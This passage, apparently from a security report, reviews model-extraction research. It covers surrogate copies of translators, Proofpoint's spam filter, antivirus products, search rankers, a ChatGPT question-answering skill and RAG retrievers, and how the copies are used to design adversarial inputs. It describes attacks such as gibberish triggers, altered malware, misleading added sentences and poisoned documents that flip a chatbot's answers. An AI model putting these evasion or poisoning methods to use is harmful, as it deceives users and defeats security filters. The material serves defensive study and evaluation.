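To design an attack, the researchers searched for tokens that would make the surrogate produce a chosen error. They couldn't shift a word slightly, as one can darken a pixel, but a translation model represents every token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. If g is the gradient of the attacker's loss, here a measure of how far the model is from making the desired error, replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ changes the loss by about

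(e′ − e) · g.

If e is (1, 0) and g is (0.5, −1), the estimated change in loss is −1.5 for a replacement at (0, 1) and −0.5 for one at (2, 1), so the first looks better. Because these estimates are approximate, the researchers ran the 50 most promising replacements at each position through the surrogate. For a 20-token sentence, that makes 1,000 trials to choose a single replacement.

They produced four kinds of error:

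- A small edit makes one chosen word or number in the translation change to another. In a cry for help about the heat, changing 100°F to 102°F made Google's German version give the temperature as 22°C, a pleasant 72°F.
- An input that looks like gibberish produces a vulgar or threatening translation.
- A phrase added to any sentence ruins its translation.
- A phrase added in the middle of a text makes the translation leave out everything that follows.

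The researchers tested the first two on 200 sentences per service. For the word changes, they tried to turn a German word into its opposite and altered 10 to 13% of the input tokens. They did not allow the attack to insert the opposite word itself into the English. The last column below is the product of the two success rates.

| Attack | Worked on the surrogate | Of those, worked on the original | Worked on both |
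|---|---|---|---|
| changed word, Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| changed word, Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| changed word, Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| gibberish, Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| gibberish, Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| gibberish, Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

Most attacks therefore failed on the real service, though a few successes would be enough for someone who wants embarrassing examples to publish.

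The phrases that work on any sentence were more reliable, though the researchers tried each kind on only one service. Adding the German word for "see" seven times to English inputs reduced the BLEU score of Systran's translations, measured against its original ones, to 5.46. Adding seven random tokens instead gave scores of about 60, so extra tokens don't explain the drop on their own. The other kind of phrase made Bing omit both the phrase and the text after it in 76 of 100 tests. The omitted text imitated secret messages, such as a meeting place, which a moderator who read only the translation would miss.

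### An independent translator as a control

To test whether an attacker needs to copy a service in order to attack it, Wallace and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on a translator trained without Google's outputs. They trained it on the WMT14 dataset, which comes with its own German translations. Attacks designed on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half the rate for the extracted surrogate.

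Both models were large Transformers trained on the same English sentences, and they differed mainly in whose German translations they learned from. The extra transfer must therefore come largely from Google's translations, which gave the surrogate some of Google's particular weaknesses. The 8.8% comes from weaknesses that the two systems share anyway.

For many attackers, though, doubling the success rate would not justify 4.5 million queries. At 8.8%, an attacker who tests each candidate on Google needs about 11 attempts per success. At 17.5%, the rate for gibberish, the attacker needs about six. The extracted surrogate saves between five and six queries per success, so an attacker would need roughly 790,000 successes to make up for the queries used to build it. The higher rate is worth more to an attacker who can't test candidates first, and someone who has already copied the service to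 avoid its fees can get that rate without building another surrogate.

The researchers don't say which kind of attack "about half" refers to, but it fits gibberish attacks, where the extracted surrogate scored 17.5% on about 176 examples. If the control had a similar number of examples, the true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percentage points. The researchers also tested only one independent model, against one service in one language direction, and another model might have done better or worse.

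A rougher comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Gibberish attacks transferred 38% of the time from an extracted surrogate to its target, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the TED data. But each of those two models had only half the training data, which may have made them less alike.

Studies of other models also suggest that a closer copy makes a better surrogate. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied classifiers that sorted text by topic or by whether it was positive, then used the copies to design misleading typos. With five times as many queries, transfer rose from 47.5% to 53.6% on news and from 64.9% to 76.5% on blogs, though it fell slightly on one set of reviews. Against the larger version of BERT, a copy of the same size gave 59.3% transfer and a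 smaller copy gave 42.7%. The study didn't include an independently trained surrogate.

Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase*, tested independent surrogates more broadly, using eight published translators. They also set a stricter standard, because an edit that makes the English meaningless proves little about the translator. Their score was

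S = 1 + damage to the translation − damage to the original text,

and an attack succeeded only if S was above 1. An edit that cost the translation 30% of its similarity to a reference, and the English 10% of its similarity to the original sentence, would score 1.2.

Attacks designed on one translator met this standard on another in 16 of 56 pairings when the attacker had human translations, and in two of 56 without them. Attacks designed on seven translators together worked on the eighth in seven of eight cases with human translations and in four of eight without. Several surrogates also work better than one with photographs. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that attacks seeking a chosen wrong answer transferred at most 0.2% of the time from one independent model, and 3.4% from several.

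An attacker can also combine the two approaches by tuning a published model on a modest number of the target's answers. Suya and colleagues list several image attacks that do this and say it can significantly improve transfer. For translation, it might provide much of the advantage of extraction with far fewer than 4.5 million queries, but Wallace and colleagues didn't test it.

### Misdirecting the copy

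Wallace and colleagues also proposed a defence that gives customers slightly different translations, chosen to teach a copier the wrong lesson. For each request, the service does the following:

1. It produces its normal translation and 100 alternatives.
2. It discards any alternative whose BLEU score against the normal translation is below a threshold.
3. It calculates how a copier's model would adjust its weights after training on each remaining alternative, and compares this with the adjustment that the normal translation would cause.
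4. It returns the alternative whose adjustment points in the most different direction. If none is different enough, it returns the normal translation.

The provider doesn't know the copier's weights, so the researchers calculated the adjustments on ten saved versions of their own translator. In the TED experiments, the service altered between 27% and 38% of its answers, depending on the threshold. Lower thresholds allow less faithful translations. One candidate translation of the sentence about rooms replaced "other places" with "another place", which changes the meaning.

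| Threshold | Fidelity of the copy | Gibberish attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| no defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

If the expected rate without copying is 11.5%, the defence removed between a fifth and two fifths of the advantage the attacker gained by copying.

This gain is modest given the drawbacks. At one setting, the copy's accuracy fell from 34.5 to 32.7 BLEU, but the service's own accuracy also fell, from 34.6 to 33.8. Every customer would bear that loss of 0.8, which is larger than the gap between the commercial copies and their originals on news. The service must also generate and analyse 100 extra translations per request, which costs money even when done in parallel. The researchers tested only copiers with the same design and sentences as the target, so a copier with a different kind of network might be harder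 to misdirect.

Cruder alterations degrade the service more for customers. He and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities that their news classifier returned. The strongest noise cut transfer from 47.5% to 20.0%, but it also cut the service's accuracy from 94.5% to 76.4%. The copy was still 89.0% accurate, presumably because training averaged out much of the noise. Altering answers only for suspected copiers, as US agencies advised language model companies to do in 2026, would leave most customers unaffected.

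### Translation by general language models

In 2020 Google, Bing and Systran used models built for translation. General language models have since outperformed such systems. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that most of the competition's 36 entrants used language models and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Dranch (2025) noted in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that the specialised engines of Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below language models on every task.

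The cost of copying has changed little since 2020. Assuming four characters per token, translating the 4.5 million sentences with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $7,700 at list price, less than Google's paid service would have charged in 2020. German often needs more tokens than English, so the actual cost would be somewhat higher.

It has become harder to tell whether a copy is as good as the original. In 2025, one entrant ranked first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower. A BLEU score within 0.6 of a current system's would therefore be weaker evidence of equal quality than it was in 2020.

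Attackers also have better surrogates to start from. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) compares more than a dozen openly available translation models, including Google's TranslateGemma. These models are free to query, and attackers can use their weights to calculate gradients without first making a copy, as Wallace and colleagues had to.

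Independently built systems can still make the same mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues asked for a Czech translation of a sentence about two nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word for "nurse". However, contributors to their benchmark look for sentences that leading models get wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often systems make the same error.

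In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of transfer more directly. They trained a language model to rewrite English text so that it was harder to translate into Italian, and rewarded the model when an automatic estimate of the translation's quality fell. The rewrites lowered quality on NLLB, Meta's open translator, from 0.63 to 0.54 when the model had trained against NLLB itself, and to 0.55 when it had trained only against a different translator, from Helsinki.

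An independent surrogate was therefore nearly as effective as the target itself for making translations worse in general. This is consistent with the 8.8% result, because causing one chosen error is harder than lowering average quality. The rewriting model may also have exploited quirks of the quality estimate, which both tests used. But ten German speakers also judged the translations to be worse, rating NLLB's German at 41 out of 100 for rewrites from a model trained against both translators, compared with 57 for the original sentences.

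Attackers may not need a translator as a surrogate. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) used a model that only predicts how hard a text is to translate to design edits that make texts harder. On a scale from 0 to 1, the edits lowered estimated translation quality by 0.13 on NLLB, 0.11 on Gemini 3 Flash and 0.09 on TranslateGemma. But the edits often changed the text's meaning completely, turning a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report into one about an old man insulting Marta at the market. Human raters scored the edited texts 2.8 out of 5 for plausibility, against 4.4 for the originals. The method is useful for building difficult tests, but it would not help someone who wants a particular message mistranslated.

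An attacker can also experiment directly on the target. *Translate your gibberish* (2023) describes a gradient-free search that found nonsense inputs that Google, DeepL and Yandex turned into wrong or offensive translations. Merkhofer and colleagues tested another direct method, which took about 313 queries per sentence. At Google's 2020 price and the average sentence length in the WMT14 data, those queries would cost 90 cents. Collecting the data for a copy through the paid service would cost as much as attacking some 14,000 sentences this way.

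## Proofpoint and antivirus products: surrogates of security filters

In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security copied part of a spam filter sold by the email security company Proofpoint. The filter wrote its scores into message headers, which email programs normally hide. The researchers collected emails with their scores and trained a small neural network to predict one score from the text. That score usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*. They studied the copy to learn what raised or lowered the score, then wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably.

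According to AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), the live system did not detect the emails. The official record from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, states only that an attacker could write emails that receive better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". Neither account gives the number of emails the researchers sent or the share that reached an inbox.

### A severity of 3.7 out of 10

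On March 30, 2020, MITRE published the finding as CVE-2019-20634 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of security flaws in particular products. Most entries concern programming mistakes, but this flaw was in the design of Proofpoint's software, which gave outsiders information they could use against Proofpoint's customers.

Each entry gets a severity score between 0 and 10, which analysts calculate from a fixed set of questions. For a flaw like this one, the score is

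6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + E,

rounded up to one decimal. C stands for the loss of confidentiality (leaked information), I for the loss of integrity (tampering) and A for the loss of availability (an outage). Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0.56 for a high one. E is larger when an attack is easier. It is 2.22 here, because the attack works over the internet without an account or any help from the victim, but is difficult to carry out. With a low loss of confidentiality and no other harm, the sum is 1.41 + 2.22 = 3.63, which rounds up to 3.7.

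The first rating was much higher. The change log in *Proofpoint Email Protection Reverse Engineering Vulnerability* (2020) shows that analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) initially considered the attack easy and both kinds of loss high. They lowered the rating on May 5, eleven days after a link to Proofpoint's reply was added to the entry. The timing suggests that the reply persuaded them, though the log doesn't include a reason for the change. The last row below is a hypothetical rating that counts a malicious email getting through as a small loss of integrity.

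| Rating | Difficulty of attack | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2020 | low | high | high | 9.1, critical |
| May 5, 2020 | high | low | none | 3.7, low |
| hypothetical | high | low | low | 4.8, medium |

The 3.7 score therefore measures the leak of information about the model but leaves out the harm that the researchers said they could do with the copy. The list's categories also fit the problem poorly. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classes the weakness as an "incorrect comparison", which hardly describes a model that outsiders can copy.

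### Proofpoint's reply

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted the report as confirmed, rated the published attack code as functional and listed every version of its Email Protection product as affected. But it argued that the attack relied on conditions that most customers' systems did not meet.

Proofpoint's first argument was that the researchers had copied an interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam, so a good score on the copy doesn't prove that an email will get through. But Proofpoint did not deny that the interim score influenced the final decision. The researchers had chosen it because it was related to the filter's other scores, including those for spam and phishing, so improving it could still have helped an email get through.

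Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. How quickly this makes a copy obsolete depends on what the updates change. If they mostly add rules for new spam campaigns and don't change how ordinary words are treated, a copy could remain useful for a long time. Proofpoint gave no figures on this.

Proofpoint's best answer to the claim of a bypass was that the "vast majority" of its customers also used a newer spam detector, which adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. An email designed using the copy would also have to get past this detector, which the copy did not imitate, and an email that worked for one recipient might fail for another. But the newer detector did not help customers who had only the older one, and Proofpoint published no test of the researchers' emails against the newer detector.

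Even if these arguments are correct, outsiders could still copy the score. In response, Proofpoint recommended a setting that keeps the scores from reaching outside senders. Customers could also remove the header from all messages, which the company said would not make the filter less effective. An attacker would then lose the scores used to train the copy, but could still train an independent surrogate.

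### Four antivirus products and 4,000 files

An antivirus product usually reveals only whether it flags a file as malicious, which is less than Proofpoint's headers revealed. It may combine machine learning with lists of known patterns and hand-written rules, so there may be no single model to copy. But it runs on the customer's own computer, so an attacker can query it as often as they like without paying per query and, if the computer is offline, without the vendor noticing.

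In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) built surrogates of four leading home antivirus products, which they did not name. They kept the products offline and queried each one at most 4,000 times. Antivirus vendors try to keep false positives (harmless files that the product flags) extremely rare, because blocking an important file can stop a computer from working. The researchers therefore measured each surrogate at a setting where it flagged only 1% of harmless files.

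Their most successful surrogate also learned from Ember, a public dataset that describes hundreds of thousands of Windows programs and labels them as malicious or harmless. Ember doesn't include the programs themselves, so nobody can use it to query an antivirus product, but a surrogate can still train on it. The training minimised

0.8 × (error on the product's verdicts) + 0.2 × (error on Ember's labels).

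This surrogate agreed with the four products on 97% to 99% of test files. Without Ember, the same kind of network agreed on only 79% to 83%. Much of the agreement therefore came from data that contained no information about the products.

Two detectors that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree. If the target is right on a share a of the files and the surrogate is right on a share b, they agree on at least a + b − 1 of them. The antivirus product AV2 classified 99.94% of the test files correctly. A surrogate that was 99% accurate on those files would agree with AV2 on at least 98.9% of them, even if its builder had never queried AV2.

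The researchers then used their surrogates to design altered malware with two published attack methods. The table shows results for the more effective method, using files designed on the surrogate that had also learned from Ember. The last four columns give the share of malware that each product detected, first offline and then after the researchers connected it to the internet and let it update.

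| Product | Agreement with surrogate | Offline, original files | Offline, altered files | Online, original files | Online, altered files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 97.4% | 89.0% | 56.2% | 88.9% | 58.2% |
| AV2 | 99.0% | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 97.8% |
| AV3 | 98.6% | 77.1% | 47.7% | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| AV4 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 76.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The copy of AV2 was the closest to its original, but AV2 caught nearly every altered file. AV3 missed more than half of the altered files when offline, but it had also missed 23% of the unaltered files, so the attack raised its miss rate by only about 29 percentage points. Rigaki and Garcia concluded that high agreement between a copy and the original product does not guarantee successful evasion, although better copies tended to produce better attacks.

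Designing the files directly on the antivirus products worked better than using surrogates, but it was very slow, and the researchers stopped one run against AV4 after 24 hours. They also warned that a product connected to the internet would easily detect such an attack. Attackers can avoid both problems by designing the files on a surrogate.

### Attacks tuned on an independent detector

Attackers can avoid querying the product by using a public detector instead. In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), Kozák, Jureček and colleagues trained a program to alter malware until a public detector missed it. They then tested the altered malware on a second public detector and eight leading commercial products. For comparison, they also tested an earlier attack program tuned on the first detector and a program that chose randomly among the same kinds of changes.

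| How the changes were chosen | Evaded the first public detector | Evaded the second public detector | Evaded commercial products, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuned by Kozák and colleagues | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| tuned by the earlier program | 76.12% | 60.1% | 2.61% |
| at random | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |

The tuned attacks almost always failed against the commercial products. Random changes did better against all eight, although one product missed 34.48% of those files while the other seven missed 8.4% on average. Mao and colleagues had similarly found that random changes to photographs misled commercial image services more often than the average designed attack.

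Kozák and colleagues concluded that attackers would need better surrogates, but extracting one from the product itself may not be enough. In Rigaki and Garcia's experiments, files designed using three public detectors evaded the antivirus products about as often as files designed using extracted surrogates. Extraction had been more useful against Google's translator, where it roughly doubled the success of attacks. Rigaki and Garcia still preferred extracted surrogates because a fixed public detector gradually becomes outdated as new malware appears.

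### Agreement without knowledge of the triggers

A surrogate can agree with a product on nearly every ordinary file without having learned what makes the product flag one. Suppose a product flags files that contain a certain marker. In a test set of 1,000 files, all 500 malicious files contain the marker and none of the 500 harmless ones do. An unusual layout appears in 490 of the malicious files and ten of the harmless ones. A surrogate that flags files with this layout, and ignores the marker, would agree with the product on 980 of the 1,000 files.

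A surrogate that learns only from the product's verdicts might learn to flag the layout instead of the marker. It would then agree with the product on 490 malicious and 490 harmless files, or 98% of the total. The difference appears only when someone alters a malicious file:

| Malicious file | Product | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| unaltered | flags it | flags it |
| layout changed, marker still there | flags it | passes it |
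| marker gone, layout unchanged | passes it | flags it |

An attacker who trusted this surrogate would choose the second file, which the product catches, and reject the third, which the product misses. Testing on additional ordinary files would not reveal the problem, because the marker and the layout nearly always occur together in them.

Agreement is therefore a poor measure of a surrogate's value to an attacker. In her thesis, *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Rigaki (2025) examined whether another measure would predict that value better. She also combined copying and evasion in a single algorithm, so that the attacker can start the attack before finishing the surrogate.

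### A surrogate that learned the triggers

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) reported a surrogate that learns which bytes trigger a detection. They studied 11 antivirus products, ten commercial and one open-source (ClamAV). For about 93% of malware samples, they could trace a product's detection to fewer than 20 bytes, in files of up to a megabyte. A surrogate that learns only from verdicts has no direct information about which bytes these are.

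The researchers therefore trained a surrogate for each product on both its verdicts and the locations of the bytes that its detections depended on. They could check the locations for ClamAV because its detection patterns are public. When they could find the matching pattern in a file, the locations overlapped it 97.39% of the time.

They compared their surrogate with two of Rigaki and Garcia's designs, which they trained on the same files using only verdicts. The last column gives the share of altered malware that each surrogate still flagged.

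| Surrogate | Agreement on ordinary files | Altered malware still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| trained on verdicts and locations | 97.43% | 89.86% |
| Rigaki and Garcia's design with added public data | 94.67% | 62.51% |
| Rigaki and Garcia's other design | 94.50% | 59.46% |

The surrogates differed by only about three percentage points on ordinary files, but by at least 27 on altered malware. The last column shows the surrogates' verdicts rather than the products', so it doesn't directly measure how well each surrogate imitated its target on altered files. A separate test suggests the products were hard to fool with general changes. Two existing attack methods, guided only by the new surrogate's verdicts, evaded the products 9.43% and 20.87% of the time on average.

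When the researchers also used the locations that the surrogate predicted, the average evasion rate rose to 83.78%, with rates for individual products ranging from about 75% to about 92%. The existing methods and the new one used the same surrogates, so most of the improvement must come from knowing the locations and from an attack designed to use them.

The researchers checked whether 48 of the altered malware files still worked, and 44 of them (91.67%) did. If the same share applied to all the evasive files, about 77% of the altered malware would both evade the product and still run, but 48 files is a small sample for such an estimate.

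The researchers also used the locations predicted by the surrogates to make nine of the 11 products flag harmless programs, with an average success rate of 81.33% across those nine. An attacker could use such false alarms to make a product block legitimate software, which is the kind of mistake vendors try hardest to avoid.

This knowledge required far more queries than agreement did. Yang and colleagues used an average of 66.53 queries per malware file, for about 120,600 files. If that average applies to each product, they made roughly 8 million queries per product, compared with Rigaki and Garcia's 4,000. They could do this because they ran the products on their own computers, with no limit on the number of scans.

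The researchers tested only static scanning, in which the product examines a file without running it, so the 83.78% does not measure the share of malware that would infect a protected computer. A product might still stop the malware when it runs, or after checking it with the vendor's online service. The study also concentrated on malware that products detect from a few bytes, which may be the easiest kind to disguise. Four of the 11 products were offline tools or had been discontinued.

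### Updates, added layers and other countermeasures

Frequent updates are a weaker defence than Proofpoint's reply implied, at least for antivirus products. Yang and colleagues tested their surrogates against later versions of seven products. Average agreement fell from 97.53% to 96.39% after three months and to 95.94% after seven. The average evasion rate of the altered files fell by only 7.26 percentage points over the seven months, and by only about 16 points even for the product that improved most.

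These figures show that a vendor can update a product regularly for months without changing much of the behavior that a surrogate has learned. To make the surrogate less accurate, an update has to replace the patterns it relies on, and adding patterns for new malware may leave the old ones in place. Spam filters may change faster than antivirus products, so the figures don't show how long the Proofpoint copy would have stayed accurate.

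Yang and colleagues suggest that vendors replace detection patterns more often, and that they keep several independent sets of patterns and choose among them at random for each scan, so that an attacker can't be sure what caused a detection. A product could also look for signs of suspicious testing before it scans a file, and return misleading answers if it finds them. Yang and colleagues did not test these defences, and they warn that some may reduce accuracy or slow the product down. A defence like PRADA, which looks for patterns across a client's queries, would have to run inside the product because the vendor can't see offline scans.

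Rigaki and Garcia point out that slowing down every scan would make surrogates more attractive to attackers, because an attacker who works directly on the product needs many more scans than one who first builds a copy with 4,000 queries.

A second layer of detection can stop an attack even if the surrogate is accurate, as long as that layer relies on different evidence. PromptRiskDB records a case in which phishing websites fooled a model that looks for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detection system caught them. The results for AV4 are consistent with this, since it detected 76.6% of the altered files offline and 99.9% online. The online test combined a connection to the vendor's service with newer updates, so it doesn't separate the two effects. AV1 could also connect and update, but its detection rate rose only from 56.2% to 58.2%.

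## Search rankers and ChatGPT: small surrogates used against text systems

Proofpoint could remove its scores from email headers, but a search engine has to show the order of its results. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) trained surrogates on that order alone and used them to find short phrases that made irrelevant passages rank higher. Spammers have long tried to do this by filling pages with search terms, but search engines have become better at detecting that.

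The researchers attacked two published ranking models, BERT-Large and MiniLM, not live search engines. Search systems often collect candidates with a fast method and then sort them with a slower neural model. The attack targeted only the sorting step, so a real spammer's page would first have to be among the candidates.

### Learning from the order of results

A neural ranker scores how well each passage matches the query, but the attacker sees only the resulting order. If passage A ranked above passage B, training reduces, in its simplest form,

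L = ln(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

where s_A and s_B are the surrogate's own scores. If the surrogate gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, L is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, L is 1.31. Only the difference between the scores counts, so the surrogate can learn the target's order without learning its scale.

For each query, Liu and colleagues paired the top 25 results with one another, giving 300 pairs, and paired each of the 25 with four lower results, giving another 100. From 6,980 real Bing queries, they obtained about 2.7 million comparisons.

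The surrogate was a smaller BERT model that had already learned to rank Wikipedia passages for questions people had asked Google. After training on MiniLM's rankings, it shared 77% of its top ten results with MiniLM. The figure was 71% when the target was BERT-Large. For comparison, two models that the researchers trained identically except for the random starting point shared 75%. The copy of MiniLM also ranked passages nearly as well as the original, scoring 89.9 to MiniLM's 90.1 on a test where 100 means a relevant passage always comes first.

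### How far the altered passages rose

For each of 100 queries, the researchers took the five lowest-ranked of about 1,000 passages and added six words to the front of each. They chose the words using the surrogate's gradients, much as Wallace and colleagues had done for translation. In the disguised version, they also favoured words that read fluently and fitted the passage. For comparison, they pasted the query itself in front of the passage.

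| Text added | Target | Passages that rose | Average rise | Reached top 100 | Reached top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| disguised words | BERT-Large | 93.8% | 417 places | 21.6% | 7.2% |
| disguised words | MiniLM | 92.2% | 373 places | 15.2% | 4.6% |
| undisguised words | BERT-Large | 95.6% | 585 places | 40.0% | 25.2% |
| undisguised words | MiniLM | 97.6% | 557 places | 33.4% | 17.2% |
| the query | BERT-Large | 100% | 950 places | 91.2% | 74.0% |
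| the query | MiniLM | 100% | 945 places | 89.8% | 68.4% |

According to the paper's introduction, the attack raised nearly 98% of passages in the rankings and brought nearly 40% into the top 100. Those figures match the results for the undisguised version of the attack, and each comes from a different target.

In one example, a passage about the French and Indian War ranked 998th for a query about the eruptions of a volcano spelt "pavolf". Adding "is known as torvolf" moved it to 65th.

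Pasting in the query worked best and required no surrogate, so the surrogate was useful mainly for disguising the changes. Three annotators each judged 50 altered passages per method. On average, they considered 70% of the disguised passages normal, compared with 10% of those with a pasted query and 12% of the undisguised ones. At one setting, an automatic spam detector flagged 14% of the disguised passages and 80% of those with a pasted query. At the strictest setting, it flagged 86% and 98%, but the paper doesn't report how many unaltered passages it would have flagged.

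The disguise removed most of the attacker's benefit. Only about one passage in 20 reached the top 20, and few people read that far. But these passages had started at the bottom, and a spammer whose page was already somewhat relevant would have fewer places to climb.

Extraction helped much more against one target than the other. A surrogate trained only on public ranking data brought 2.4% of passages into MiniLM's top 50, compared with 10.2% for a copy of MiniLM and 3.8% for a copy of BERT-Large. But against BERT-Large, the copy of MiniLM did nearly as well as the copy of BERT-Large (13.2% versus 14.4%).

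### A $50 copy of one ChatGPT skill

Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Model Leeching*, copied one skill of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, finding the answer to a question in a given passage. They used SQuAD, a public collection of about 100,000 questions whose answers are phrases in the accompanying passages. They collected 83,335 usable answers from ChatGPT in 48 hours for $50, not including the cost of training the copy.

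The best copy, based on a published model called RoBERTa-Large, gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words, was 87%. If ChatGPT answers "in 2005" and the copy answers "2005", for example, the F1 score is 67%. The copy exactly matched the correct SQuAD answers 75% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 74% of the time.

The researchers then adapted an older attack, AddSent, which adds a false sentence to the passage to mislead the model. In one passage, the Woods Hole Research Center predicted that the Amazon forest could survive only three years of drought. The added sentence attributed a similar prediction about "the Bezos forest" to Stark Industries. When asked who had made the prediction about the Amazon, both ChatGPT and the copy answered "Stark Industries".

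Before any selection, the attack succeeded 28% of the time on the copy and 26% on ChatGPT. The researchers then generated more variants, kept the 7,205 that worked best on the copy and sent them to ChatGPT. They reported increases of 26% on the copy and 11% on ChatGPT, without saying whether these were relative increases or percentage points:

| Reading of the increase | Success on the copy | Success on ChatGPT |
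|---|---|---|
| percentage points | 28% to 54% | 26% to 37% |
| relative | 28% to 35% | 26% to 29% |

The axis of the paper's chart runs to 70%, which fits a gain in percentage points better than a relative gain. If the gain is in percentage points, the relative gain against ChatGPT was about 42%.

The copy saved little money. The 83,335 answers from ChatGPT cost $50, and at that price, testing 7,205 examples on it directly would have cost about $4. The copy would pay for itself only after more than 80,000 trials. Its main advantage was secrecy, and RAND's *Model Extraction* likewise describes stolen models as safe "training ranges" for attackers.

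It is also unclear how much the copying contributed. Birch and colleagues had trained a second set of models on SQuAD's original human answers, but they didn't report sending ChatGPT any examples selected using those models. Such a model might have worked nearly as well, and training it would have required no queries to ChatGPT.

### Why a narrow copy can be enough

The paper describes its copies as 100 times smaller than ChatGPT, but its own figures (175 billion parameters for ChatGPT and at most 123 million for the copies) make them more than 1,400 times smaller. The attacker didn't need the copies to write programs or hold conversations, which models that small can't do.

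A copy's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. An attacker who wants to plant a misleading sentence only needs to predict which phrase the target will pick from a passage. If the copy picks the same phrase for the same reasons, its failures at other tasks don't matter. Question-answering models of very different sizes may all tend to pick answers from a sentence that resembles the question, and a small copy can reveal that shared weakness.

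The copy still has to share the original's weakness, and the antivirus surrogates showed that agreement on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee this. If the gains were in percentage points, 54% of the selected examples fooled the copy but only 37% fooled ChatGPT. A copy trained on a narrow task is also of little use for attacking anything outside that task.

Researchers have since copied other single skills. *JudgeStealer* (2026) extends the approach to language models that grade other models' answers, and distinguishes copying a model's behaviour from attacks that recover its weights or architecture.

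### Chatbots that look things up

Many chatbots search for documents and base their answers on what they find, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, so anyone who can influence the search can influence the answer. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot repeat the documents it had retrieved and used them to train a surrogate of its hidden retriever. They then added short phrases to three to ten documents on one side of a controversial question, so that the retriever would return those documents and the chatbot's answer would favor that side.

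They compared this surrogate with the same published BERT ranker before it had learned from the target. The table converts their percentages into counts, for 30 topics pushed in each of two directions:

| Target retriever | Answers flipped, published ranker | Answers flipped, extracted surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 25 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Co-Condenser | 13 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| ANCE | 22 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
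| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14 of 60 | 21 of 60 |

Extraction helped every time, raising the total number of successes from 74 to 103 out of 240. But the attacker could have achieved more than two thirds of those successes without copying anything. The researchers had built the chatbot themselves. They did not report an attack on ChatGPT, although in a pilot it also repeated text it had found on the web.

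In *SentAttack*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) needed only the ten documents that a system returned for each query. They submitted each of those documents as a new query, which produced up to 100 more, and trained the surrogate to rank the original ten higher. To promote a document, they attached a relevant one to it and replaced some words with synonyms. This brought 35.2% of documents into the top ten, compared with 38.8% when they designed the changes on the target itself. The 2022 method of Liu and colleagues, which added six words, brought in 12.7% on the same dataset, though attaching a whole document is a much less subtle change.

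A second ranking model removed most of the benefit. When it re-sorted the 100 retrieved documents, the altered ones ranked about 75th on average, and only 8.2% of them were in the top ten. A chatbot that uses only the first few results would rarely receive them. The chatbot that Chen and colleagues attacked passed the retriever's top three results straight to the language model.

Commercial retrieval models can also be copied. Cohere and OpenAI sell embeddings, lists of numbers that a search system compares to find related texts. Embeddings reveal far more about a model than a ranking does. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports that a small copy of Cohere's model scored higher than the original on the kind of data the copy had trained on, while a copy of OpenAI's model scored lower than the original. The paper suggests that Cohere's model was easier to copy because it had probably started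 from BERT, as the copies had.

### Open models as surrogates

An attacker can also use an openly available model as a surrogate and never query the target. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a small Qwen1.5 model to hide documents from seven retrievers by adding ten tokens to each. They didn't know what users would ask, so they used a language model to generate likely queries.

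The effect was modest. On the retriever from the surrogate's own Qwen1.5 family, the share of relevant documents in the top 50 fell from 44.2% to 37.5%. On five other retrievers it fell by 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points, and on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B by 0.4. Someone trying to hide a particular document would therefore usually fail, although the same altered text could affect several search systems at once.

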